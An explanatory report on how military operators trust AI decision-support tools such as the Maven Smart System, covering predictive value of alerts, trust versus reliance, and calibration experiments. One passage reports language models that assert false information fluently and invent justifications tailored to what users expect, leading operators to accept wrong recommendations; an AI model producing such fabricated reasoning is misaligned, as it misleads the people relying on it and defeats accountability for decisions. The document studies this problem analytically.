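# Operator trust in AI decision-support tools and its effect on decision speed

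## AI decision aids in operations rooms and how they err

A decision-support tool is software that offers an alert, an identification, a forecast or a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Doctors, pilots and air traffic controllers use such tools, and armed forces increasingly do too. Military tools are used where people must decide quickly on partial information, such as in an air defence cabin, a ship's operations room, or a headquarters where staff plan the next day's strikes. Many now rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit the software to examples instead of writing its rules. Some also contain a language model, a program that generates text in answer to ordinary questions.

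A person using a decision-support tool keeps the decision, at least formally, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without a further human choice. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover tools that only analyse intelligence or recommend targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. What happens between the recommendation and the decision therefore depends heavily on the people involved and on their trust, meaning their attitude that the tool will help them when they depend on it. Whether that trust is justified depends on how often the tool errs and whether anyone can tell when it has.

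### From sensor to commander

Military decisions pass through several stages. Radars, satellites, drone cameras and radio intercepts produce raw data. An operator uses a tool to process the data and either acts on its output or passes it on. A staff of intelligence, planning, logistics and legal officers turns the reports into options. The commander, who has the authority to decide, chooses one and is accountable for it. In an air defence unit, the whole chain may be a few people with a few minutes to decide. By contrast, the American cycle for planning daily air sorties takes 72 hours, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

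The tool's output changes between the sensor and the commander. Close to the sensor, it is usually an alert that a radar track (the path a system builds up from repeated echoes of one object) needs attention. An identification labels the object, for example as a missile launcher or an airliner. For the staff, the tool may rank targets by importance or aircraft by suitability for a strike. It may also propose a course of action, which is one of several plans for using forces that a staff puts to its commander. At any stage, a language model can summarize intelligence reports, answer typed questions, or draft plans.

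In an illustration by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, one system does nearly all of this. Analysts ask it to find and rank targets. It uses intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of likely civilian harm for each entry. A targeting analyst picks an entry and asks for strike options. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station. The revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

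The commander sees a plan based on a ranking, which is itself based on identifications. An error made near the sensor can pass through each of these steps into the plan and look no different from the correct information around it.

### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system's main screen as a map that combines many data feeds (179 at US Central Command in 2024). Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets on the map, and human analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available strike aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack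 without leaving the program.

In late 2024 the system gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which let commanders generate target lists by type, rank them, and get new lists from damage reports within minutes (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over terms of use and turned to other suppliers.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With the help of the Maven Smart System, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September.

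Officials say the system saves a great deal of time, but their figures measure different things. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut processes that took hours and sometimes days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name a particular system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said almost the same about "targeting timelines" in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, without defining where they start or stop. He also said that the work of synchronising targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, draw on press reporting to describe a more modest gain, with information reaching senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. An Air Force general cited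 in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* said that getting threat intelligence into a cockpit took two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

A large saving of this sort is plausible. Project Maven's founding director, quoted by CSIS, said that before such systems people spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Software can remove most of the time spent assembling data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven also matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But results from exercises may not hold in war, and the wartime figures come from the people who run or command the effort. Those figures mostly describe how fast information moves. Decision time, from the arrival of the problem to the order, also includes any checking and rework, which none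 of the figures isolates.

Time pressure may well have shifted to checking the tool's outputs. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), describes the time operators have to review a target as "exceedingly small". How much that matters depends on how many of the tool's outputs are wrong, which is harder to tell from its test results than one might expect.

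### Misses, false alarms and predictive value

A tool that raises alerts can miss a hostile track or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Developers usually report the hit rate, which is the share of hostile tracks that the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless tracks that it flags. An operator who has just received an alert needs to know instead how likely that alert is to be true. The predictive value, which is the share of the tool's alerts that are true, measures this. It depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are hostile.

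Suppose that 2% of radar tracks are hostile, and that the tool flags 90% of hostile tracks and 5% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 tracks, 20 would be hostile and 980 harmless. The tool would flag 18 of the hostile tracks and 49 of the harmless ones, so about 73% of its alerts would be false.

| | Hostile tracks | Harmless tracks | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Tool stays silent | 2 | 931 | 933 |
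| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alerts, 18 are true. The predictive value is 18/67, or about 27%, so nearly three alerts in four are false. The general formula is:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the numbers above, this gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), again about 0.27. The tool is working as designed, but harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the hostile tracks can.

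Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The tool classifies 949 of 1,000 tracks correctly (94.9%), but a broken tool that never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly and miss every attack. Of the 933 tracks the tool does not flag, 931 are harmless. An operator could reasonably relax when the tool raises no alert and doubt the alerts it does raise, although either of the two missed attacks could sink the ship.

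The same tool can also look far better in a trial than at sea. Testers may make half the tracks hostile so that they have plenty of attacks to measure, and the predictive value is then about 95%. With the same software, it falls to 82% when 20% of tracks are hostile, and to below 2% when one in a thousand is. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a paper on American defence and security equipment, describes how systems that perform well in developers' tests can raise too many false alarms for operators, a problem the usual test metrics do not show.

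One remedy is to require stronger evidence before the tool raises an alert, but the tool then misses more threats. If a stricter setting cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and the hit rate to 70%, the predictive value would rise to about 59%, and the tool would miss 6 of the 20 hostile tracks instead of 2. Designers who fear a missed missile will resist the stricter setting. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* automation, a study of people working with fallible aids, describes the same trade-off: where hazards are rare, keeping misses low increases false alarms.

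The cry-wolf paper proposes arranging systems in tiers, so that later ones check what earlier ones have flagged. Suppose a second tool with the same error rates checked the 67 alerts, and its mistakes were independent of the first tool's. About 87% of the alerts it confirmed would be true, but the hit rate would drop to 81%. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two tools that read the same radar are likely to misread the same odd echo.

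Low predictive value is common outside the military too. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, cite studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms in hospital units were false or clinically insignificant. This range includes correct readings that call for no action, but those interrupt a nurse much as false alarms do. Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 73% in the radar example, while others use it to mean the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, which is 5%.

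### How errors differ by output

These calculations assume that somebody eventually learns which tracks were hostile. This is usually a fair assumption for identifications, because even if the operator is unsure in the moment, another sensor or a later image can show whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. In *From Reliability to Fit*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that ordinary reliability testing works for such outputs because people can verify them and retrain the model where it fails.

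Checking an AI tool's output helps only if the evidence is current and independent of whatever produced the output. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Checking the same maps again would not have caught the error. AI's role in the strike remains unclear. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause, while other reports blamed over-reliance on AI, among other causes. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

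A ranked list can mislead even when every item is correctly identified. The order may reflect the wrong priority. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Omissions are harder to notice than bad entries, since nothing prompts an operator working down a list to look for what is missing. Software that proposes courses of action may also fail to include the best one.

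A language model's false statements can be as fluent as its true ones, so they may not give the operator the warning that a blurred image or a weak radar return would. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes models that confidently assert false information and invent justifications for their recommendations. These justifications tend to fit what the user expects to hear, and research cited in the paper found that they make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. The operator may still be able to check a statement about a position or a date, but has to decide to do so with nothing on the screen to suggest the need.

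It may never be possible to tell whether a forecast of what an enemy will do was right. Probasco and colleagues contrast such forecasts with those of a ballistic missile's path, which follows known physical laws, and of the weather, which can be checked against abundant records. Human intentions can be observed only indirectly, past cases are few (perhaps hundreds for something like an uprising), and the adversary is trying to deceive. Pfaff adds that even the outcome does not settle the matter, because the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation may succeed. If a predicted attack does not happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or the defender's preparations may have deterred the enemy.

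Nobody can calculate a predictive value for outputs of that kind the way they can for radar alerts. Some forecasts can be checked, such as whether unrest breaks out within a set number of weeks, and a unit could track how often those are right. Probasco and colleagues suggest a more honest way to display forecasts. A system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of showing a 90% chance of an uprising. An operator can then at least ask how many cases there were and how closely they resembled the current one.

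Military writing about these tools relies on two claims. The first is that low trust slows decisions, because an operator who doubts the tool will check everything or work around it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that operators in the field bypass systems they do not trust. Computer security research offers some evidence that low trust slows decisions. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), analysts took 40% longer, at the median, when 86% of their alerts were false than other analysts did when 50% were. However, the experimenters varied the share of false alerts, and slower work need not mean lower trust. The second claim is that explanations secure accountability, because an operator who can see the tool's reasons can justify its output to the commander, who can then answer for the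 decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to preserve readable records of how a system reached its output. Those records would have to reflect the system's actual reasoning, but Probasco and colleagues describe invented justifications that do not reflect it.

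## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The claim that low trust slows decisions links an unobservable attitude to a measurable delay. The operator's choice to accept, check or ignore the tool's output comes between the two. Researchers have used "trust" to mean both the attitude and the behaviour, which explains some of the apparent conflicts between their findings.

### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People therefore don't need to trust a tool that is certain to be right, or one whose failure would not harm them.

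The most cited earlier definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Some writers go further and treat trust as the act of depending on them. Lee and See distinguish these using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator may believe that a tool rarely mislabels airliners. That belief supports trust, which inclines the operator to accept the next label. Accepting it is reliance, the behaviour of using the tool's output, whatever the attitude behind it.

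The sequence can stop at any point. An operator may trust a tool and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. If trust meant use, these cases would count as distrust. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that the terminology is still unsettled. Some writers use "trust" only for the intention, such as a driver's willingness to follow the navigation system's route, and call the attitude behind it "perceived trustworthiness".

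A tool's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, above all how often it is right and in which situations. Operators can seldom observe these properties directly, so they judge by appearances, which can mislead them. Lee and See cite one experiment in which more realistic imagery made people trust and use a tool's cues to possible targets more, and another in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Neither change makes the advice more accurate. A trustworthy tool can also be hard to judge, because the best-performing algorithm may be too complicated for its users to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable tool may therefore sometimes be the better choice, though they do not say how often.

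Reliance also depends on operators' confidence in their own ability to do the task. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, operators tended to take manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automation was low. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. People can also misjudge how their own ability compares with the automation's. In one study, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed exactly as well as they did, since it was built from the participants' own behaviour. An air defence operator may therefore overrule a tool because she distrusts it or because she is highly confident in herself, and better software would only help with the distrust.

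### Disposition, situation and experience

In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust machines in general. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as risk and time pressure. Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs.

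An operator's disposition, situation and experience with the tool all affect trust at once. Someone who generally likes new technology may still be wary of a tool when a mistake could bring down an airliner, and warier still after it has raised two false alarms. Distinguishing these influences is useful because each calls for a different response. A unit can do little about disposition except choose its operators, but it can change their working conditions and the practice they get with the tool.

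The layers of trust are hard to separate in practice. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, found that military pilots scored higher than non-pilots on a questionnaire about trusting technology in general (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). The pilots were also 17 years older on average, and a flying career involves long experience with automation. Trust that appears dispositional in a study may therefore have been learned elsewhere.

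### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished "compliance", which is acting when a warning system raises an alert, from "reliance", which is staying passive when the system is silent. Since "reliance" usually covers any use of a tool's output, "relying on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's second term.

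In Meyer's analysis, operators' compliance with alerts should depend on the alerts' predictive value, which is the share that are true (27% in the earlier radar example). Their reliance on silence should depend on the share of silences that are correct (99.8%). False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, while misses should reduce reliance on silence.

The arithmetic mostly supports this. If the radar tool raised twice as many false alarms (98 instead of 49), its predictive value would fall from 27% to about 16%, but the chance that an unflagged track was hostile would barely change. If it caught only 9 hostile tracks instead of 18, that chance would rise from about 0.2% to 1.2%. But the predictive value would also fall to about 16%, because there would be fewer true alerts among the same 49 false ones. Even a rational operator should therefore comply a little less with a tool that misses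 more hostile tracks.

The first experimental evidence came from *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students used a warning indicator to help them find signals on a display. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. The results suggested that complying with warnings and relying on their absence might be separate dimensions of trust.

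Later work found compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting its silence) only partly separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an automated aid for the monitoring. An aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both. Going by error rates alone, one would expect the opposite, since false alarms hardly change how safe it is to trust a silence. One plausible reason is that a false alarm is conspicuous, while a miss may pass unnoticed. Research cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* suggests that people's dependence on a tool varies with how obvious its errors are. If so, designers who accept many false alarms to avoid misses may lose some of the benefit, because operators will also start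 to doubt the silences.

### Using a tool too much or too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms misuse, for relying on automation that does not deserve it, and disuse, for rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes US Army operators who reject the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand, using a long checklist that gives them more chances to make a mistake.

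Automation bias is a narrower term than misuse. It means following a tool's wrong output, or missing something because the tool did not flag it. Researchers usually use the term for a person who deferred to the tool despite having contrary evidence available. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and the operator has nothing better to go on, following it is the best policy, even though the operator will be wrong five times. An investigator can call one of those five errors misuse only by showing that the operator could have known better.

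Algorithm aversion is a form of disuse in which people reject a tool's output even though the tool is known to do at least as well as the alternative. An operator who rejects a new tool with no track record is only being cautious. People's stated preferences do not always reveal aversion. In work by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Lee and See, people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one but were more likely to disuse it.

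### Where behaviour is a poor guide to trust

Operators can rely on a tool they do not trust. Suppose an air defence operator distrusts her tool, but a missile will arrive in 40 seconds and she has no other way to sort the tracks. She follows the tool, so counting the recommendations she accepted would overstate her trust. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, warn that experimenters can create this problem by overloading participants, who will then comply with a tool they do not trust.

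Conversely, an operator may trust the tool but have orders to check it. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, drone operators had instructions in their mission briefing to confirm or deny every vehicle that a target identification tool reported, so even an operator who trusted the tool completely would have checked. In a headquarters, such an order may reflect the commander's doubts about the tool or a legal requirement, but the checking reveals little about how much the operator trusts the tool.

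An operator may agree with a tool without relying on it. If she has already identified a track from its speed and radio signals, and the tool then gives the same label, she would have made the same decision without it. Suppose an operator working alone classifies 80% of tracks correctly as hostile or harmless, and a tool classifies 90% correctly, with independent errors. They will agree on 74% of tracks even if she never looks at the tool's output (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%). If the tool's accuracy drops to 70%, agreement falls to 62%, which researchers could mistake for a loss of trust. To tell the difference, they have to record her judgement before she sees the output.

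### Seventeen aviators in a flight simulation

The US Army's aeromedical laboratory has directly tested whether stated trust predicts use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) recruited 17 active-duty aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, simultaneously monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources.

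Automation could take over any of these jobs. The aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt, which appeared when their performance on a job fell below a threshold. (Ranes and colleagues call accepting this offer of help "compliance", whereas Meyer uses the term for acting on a warning.) The automation was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist about their trust in, and distrust of, the system they had just used.

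Aviators who were more trusting in general also reported more trust after the trials, although this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Neither trust score predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted prompts, and none of these results was close to significant.

The type of task made a much larger difference. In 68 trials, the aviators handed over resource management to the automation in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They accepted prompts more often when their workload was higher, and kept the automation on longer when they had started it themselves. Its accuracy had no detectable effect on how much they used it, perhaps because, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, 70% accuracy already seemed good enough.

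An extra 10% of time with the automation switched on was associated with a 1.06-point increase in task score. Using the automation did not make the work feel easier, possibly because the aviators kept monitoring it.

With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, because a simple correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The aviators also completed the checklist after each trial, when they had already decided how much to use the automation. The automation did a job for them in a simulation where mistakes had no consequences, which is quite different from deciding whether to believe that a track is hostile. The results are good evidence that a trust score cannot replace a measurement of use, but much weaker evidence that trust has no effect.

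In earlier process-control experiments that Lee and See review, an equation for how trust changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. The same analysis found that operators tended to keep relying on the automation as much as they had before, which may explain some of the fit.

More recent research on AI tools suggests a looser connection between trust and reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. In the only study that deliberately exposed people to the tool's errors, reliance fell less than stated trust. In another, describing a decision as high-risk changed people's stated trust more than their reliance.

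### Questionnaires, live ratings and behaviour

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about operators' reasons, which records of button presses don't show. But operators usually answer them after the task, and a total score can hide differences that matter. Wilson and colleagues had 22 Army drone operators fly an hour-long simulated mission with a target identification tool that was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the rest. Scores on two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. But when asked whether they believed the system over themselves when uncertain, operators with the better tool scored 1.36 points higher. That question compares the tool with the operator's own judgement, so it measures self-confidence as well as trust. The difference may also be due to chance, because each group had only 11 people and single questions were picked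 out of longer questionnaires.

A rating that people update as they work avoids the delay. Hartzler and colleagues tested one with 28 people, including 11 who had served in the military. Participants directed four or eight simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors, and could press a key at any time to raise or lower a trust score between 1 and 5. A tool suggested flight paths, which alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Hartzler and colleagues took accepting a set of suggestions unread as a sign of high trust, reading it before deciding as a sign of moderately low trust, and dismissing it unread as a sign of very low trust.

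Participants read 81% of the 841 sets before deciding. They accepted only 23 sets unread and dismissed 96. They accepted sets unread more often when trust scores were higher, but the overall association between scores and behaviour was modest. First impressions seemed to last, as participants later rejected more of the good suggestions in missions that began with poor ones. Trust scores had no meaningful correlation with how well people did in the search.

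Scielzo and Lin repeated the test in an F-16 simulator with 14 military pilots and 14 people who had little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tool gave each of five possible targets a confidence score for being real and not a decoy. Live trust ratings averaged 3.82 in missions where the tool was accurate throughout or at the start, and 2.37 in the others. So the ratings followed the tool's accuracy much more clearly than in the drone study.

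Yet the live ratings did not correlate significantly with participants' accuracy or with how often they followed the tool. A shortened version of a questionnaire they completed after each mission correlated significantly with both (0.41 and 0.48). In their discussion, Scielzo and Lin nevertheless describe both measures as related to performance. The difference between the measures is surprising, because a live rating ought to be closer to behaviour. One possible explanation is that by the end of a mission, participants had learned which of their decisions were right, so their questionnaire answers partly reflected how well the mission had gone.

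Live ratings have practical problems too. Hartzler's participants often ignored the on-screen prompt until a researcher reminded them, so their last rating could reflect an attitude that had since changed. The reminders may also have added to their workload. And a single rating for the whole tool cannot show that an operator doubts its alerts but relies on the absence of alerts.

Behavioural records show what participants did without interrupting them, but not why they did it. In the drone study, the suggested paths did not update as the drones moved, so a drone whose operator accepted late had to fly back to where it had been. A participant could refuse a suggestion for that reason alone. In the F-16 study, participants were under rules of engagement to treat a confidence score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, so some of their compliance may have been obedience to the rules rather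 than trust in the tool. They could also inspect the data from each aircraft's sensors, and those who did would have agreed more often with an accurate tool whether they trusted it or not.

An experiment on trust and decision time would need to record the operator's trust rating before each decision, what the operator checked, and ideally the answer the operator gave before seeing the tool's output. Giving that answer also takes time, so the researchers would have to time it separately.

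### What service members say they trust

Surveys can reach many more officers than a simulator can, but they measure only stated trust. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, described two survey experiments in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In October 2023, he surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each read nine scenarios about a new AI-enhanced military technology in a hypothetical war, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. The scenarios randomly varied nine features of the technology, its results and its oversight, and the officers gave more than 800 ratings in total.

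Officers reported more trust when the technology was used for non-lethal tasks such as intelligence collection, when humans supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified targets. Trust fell sharply for autonomous systems that carried out strikes. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable. They also trusted the technology more when it kept civilian casualties low, protected friendly forces, contributed more to the mission and complied with international law. A lack of oversight lowered trust even when the scenario mentioned that China or Russia was adopting similar systems.

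Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 officer cadets, who gave more than 4,000 ratings. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with a system that misidentified targets more often, particularly if it contributed a great deal to the mission.

Neither sample represents the US military as a whole, and the respondents were judging descriptions of systems they had never used. The features were varied at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that they changed the answers, but it is less clear that the answers measure trust in Lee and See's sense. International oversight raised the ratings, although it does not make a system better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles. The officers seem to have judged both whether the technology would work and whether it would be right to use it, and an operator at a console may answer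 those two questions differently.

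## Calibrated trust and how users reach it

The officers in Lushenko's surveys gave higher trust ratings to systems that misidentified fewer targets. They were right to trust those systems more, but the ratings do not show whether they trusted any of the systems to the right degree. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, defines calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly with a system's capabilities and actual performance. But a tool performs better in some situations than in others, so trust that matches its average performance can still be wrong in every one of them.

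### Average match, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "calibration" for the overall correspondence between trust and capability. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when the tool's capability changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or condition. An operator with specific trust may believe a tool's labels for airliners but not for small drones, or believe both less in heavy rain.

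Suppose a tool identifies 95% of tracks correctly by day and 65% at night, and half of all tracks appear at night. Ana, an operator, believes the tool is right 80% of the time, day and night. Her belief matches the tool's average accuracy, but it is 15 points too low by day and 15 points too high at night. Ben, another operator, believes the tool is right 85% of the time by day and 55% at night. He underrates it by 10 points throughout, but his trust drops 30 points at night, as the tool's accuracy does.

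Ben will make better decisions. Suppose each operator, working alone, classifies 75% of tracks correctly at any hour and follows the tool whenever it seems more accurate than that.

| Policy | Correct by day | Correct at night | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool (Ana) | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Follow the tool by day only (Ben) | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Never follow the tool | 75% | 75% | 75% |

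A commander who compared each operator's average trust with the tool's average accuracy would wrongly pick Ana as the better judge of it.

Only some errors of trust change what an operator does. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation about software that flies a fighter in a dogfight, uses definitions from Okamura and Yamada that count only these errors. Over-trust means rating the tool above oneself when it is worse, and under-trust means rating it below oneself when it is better. By this standard, Ana over-trusts the tool at night. Her error by day is just as large but harmless, because she follows the tool anyway. If she could classify 85% of tracks correctly on her own, she would never follow the tool, and her mistake would reduce her accuracy by day instead.

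Measuring calibration with a single number can miss relevant evidence. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot system that estimated its own trustworthiness and the user's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. It treated a large gap between the two as a problem to correct. After 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task. They recommend comparing the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores.

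Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, set a much stricter standard. They use "trust" to mean reliance, and call it perfectly calibrated when a person can tell in each case whether the AI is right. They measure miscalibration as the reward lost compared with the best possible decisions. This is a harsh test of anyone's trust, since Ben would fall short on one daytime track in 20 even if nothing distinguished the tool's errors from its correct answers. The measure is still useful for estimating how much decisions could gain from better information.

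### Calibrated confidence

Many tools attach a confidence figure to each output. These figures are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that about 80% of outputs marked 80% are correct. This calibration doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts the tool. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. For example, it might rain on only 70% of the days for which a model forecasts a 90% chance of rain. An operator who has learned to read that model's 90% as 70% has calibrated trust in it, even though its confidence figures are badly calibrated.

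Engineers often measure the problem as expected calibration error. They sort the outputs into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were right:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of outputs × |share right − average stated confidence|)

A tool can have a low score even if its figures are uninformative. If the tool in the example marked every identification 80%, its calibration error would be zero, because 80% of its identifications are right, but Ana couldn't use the figures to decide when to follow it. She could if the tool marked them 95% by day and 65% at night, which would also give an error of zero.

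### Learning from outcomes

Operators can learn when a tool fails if they see its errors promptly and the failures follow a visible pattern. *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment in which 16 people searched aerial images for an object. For each image, participants chose between an automated pointer, which appeared at once but was right 70% of the time, and a pointer from a "commander", which was always right but took five seconds to appear. The automated pointer failed when its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. The screen showed the age of the data, the number of sensors, or both. When the automated pointer was wrong, it disappeared during the search.

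Over 572 trials each, participants mostly learned to choose the appropriate pointer, but on average they overestimated how often the automated one was right. Like Ben, they adjusted their trust to the conditions but misjudged the tool's average accuracy, though he underestimated it. They may have overestimated it because they used the automated pointer mainly when it worked. When they chose the commander's pointer, they did not find out whether the automated one would have failed.

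Feedback in operations is often similarly selective. An operator who dismisses an alert about a distant vehicle may never learn what the vehicle was. Good tools also make few errors for users to learn from, and people tend to give those few extra weight. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has used a tool only in good conditions has had no chance to learn how it behaves in bad ones.

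In military operations, feedback may also come late, after a series of decisions that involved several tools. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this in a naval game with 26 players. Each player commanded a carrier group for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, they had 30 seconds to divide five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. The screen showed a running score, but the effect of each decision emerged gradually and mixed with the effects of others.

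Defence timing mattered most in this game. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser tended to send a batch as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, however, players often kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack, which had less effect on the score. Parakh and Feigh conclude that delayed feedback led players to blame the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

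The players seem to have corrected the wrong thing, but the experiment cannot show that delayed feedback was the cause, because no group played with immediate feedback. Half the players also saw a confidence score with each recommendation. Parakh and Feigh analysed both halves together, so it is unclear whether the scores helped anyone identify the weaker advice. Headquarters staff could easily face the same difficulty. If they lose an aircraft after using one tool to locate air defences and another to plan the route, they may begin to doubt the wrong tool.

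### Reputation, training and self-confidence

Before operators have used a tool, they depend on what others tell them about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave most of them advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described the adviser as having either "extensive testing and training" or testing that was still under way. People changed their answer in 23% of all cases with advice. They were more likely to do so when the adviser had completed its testing, but for AI advice the difference was only about 1.7 percentage points. People who trusted AI less in general paid less attention to the adviser's testing.

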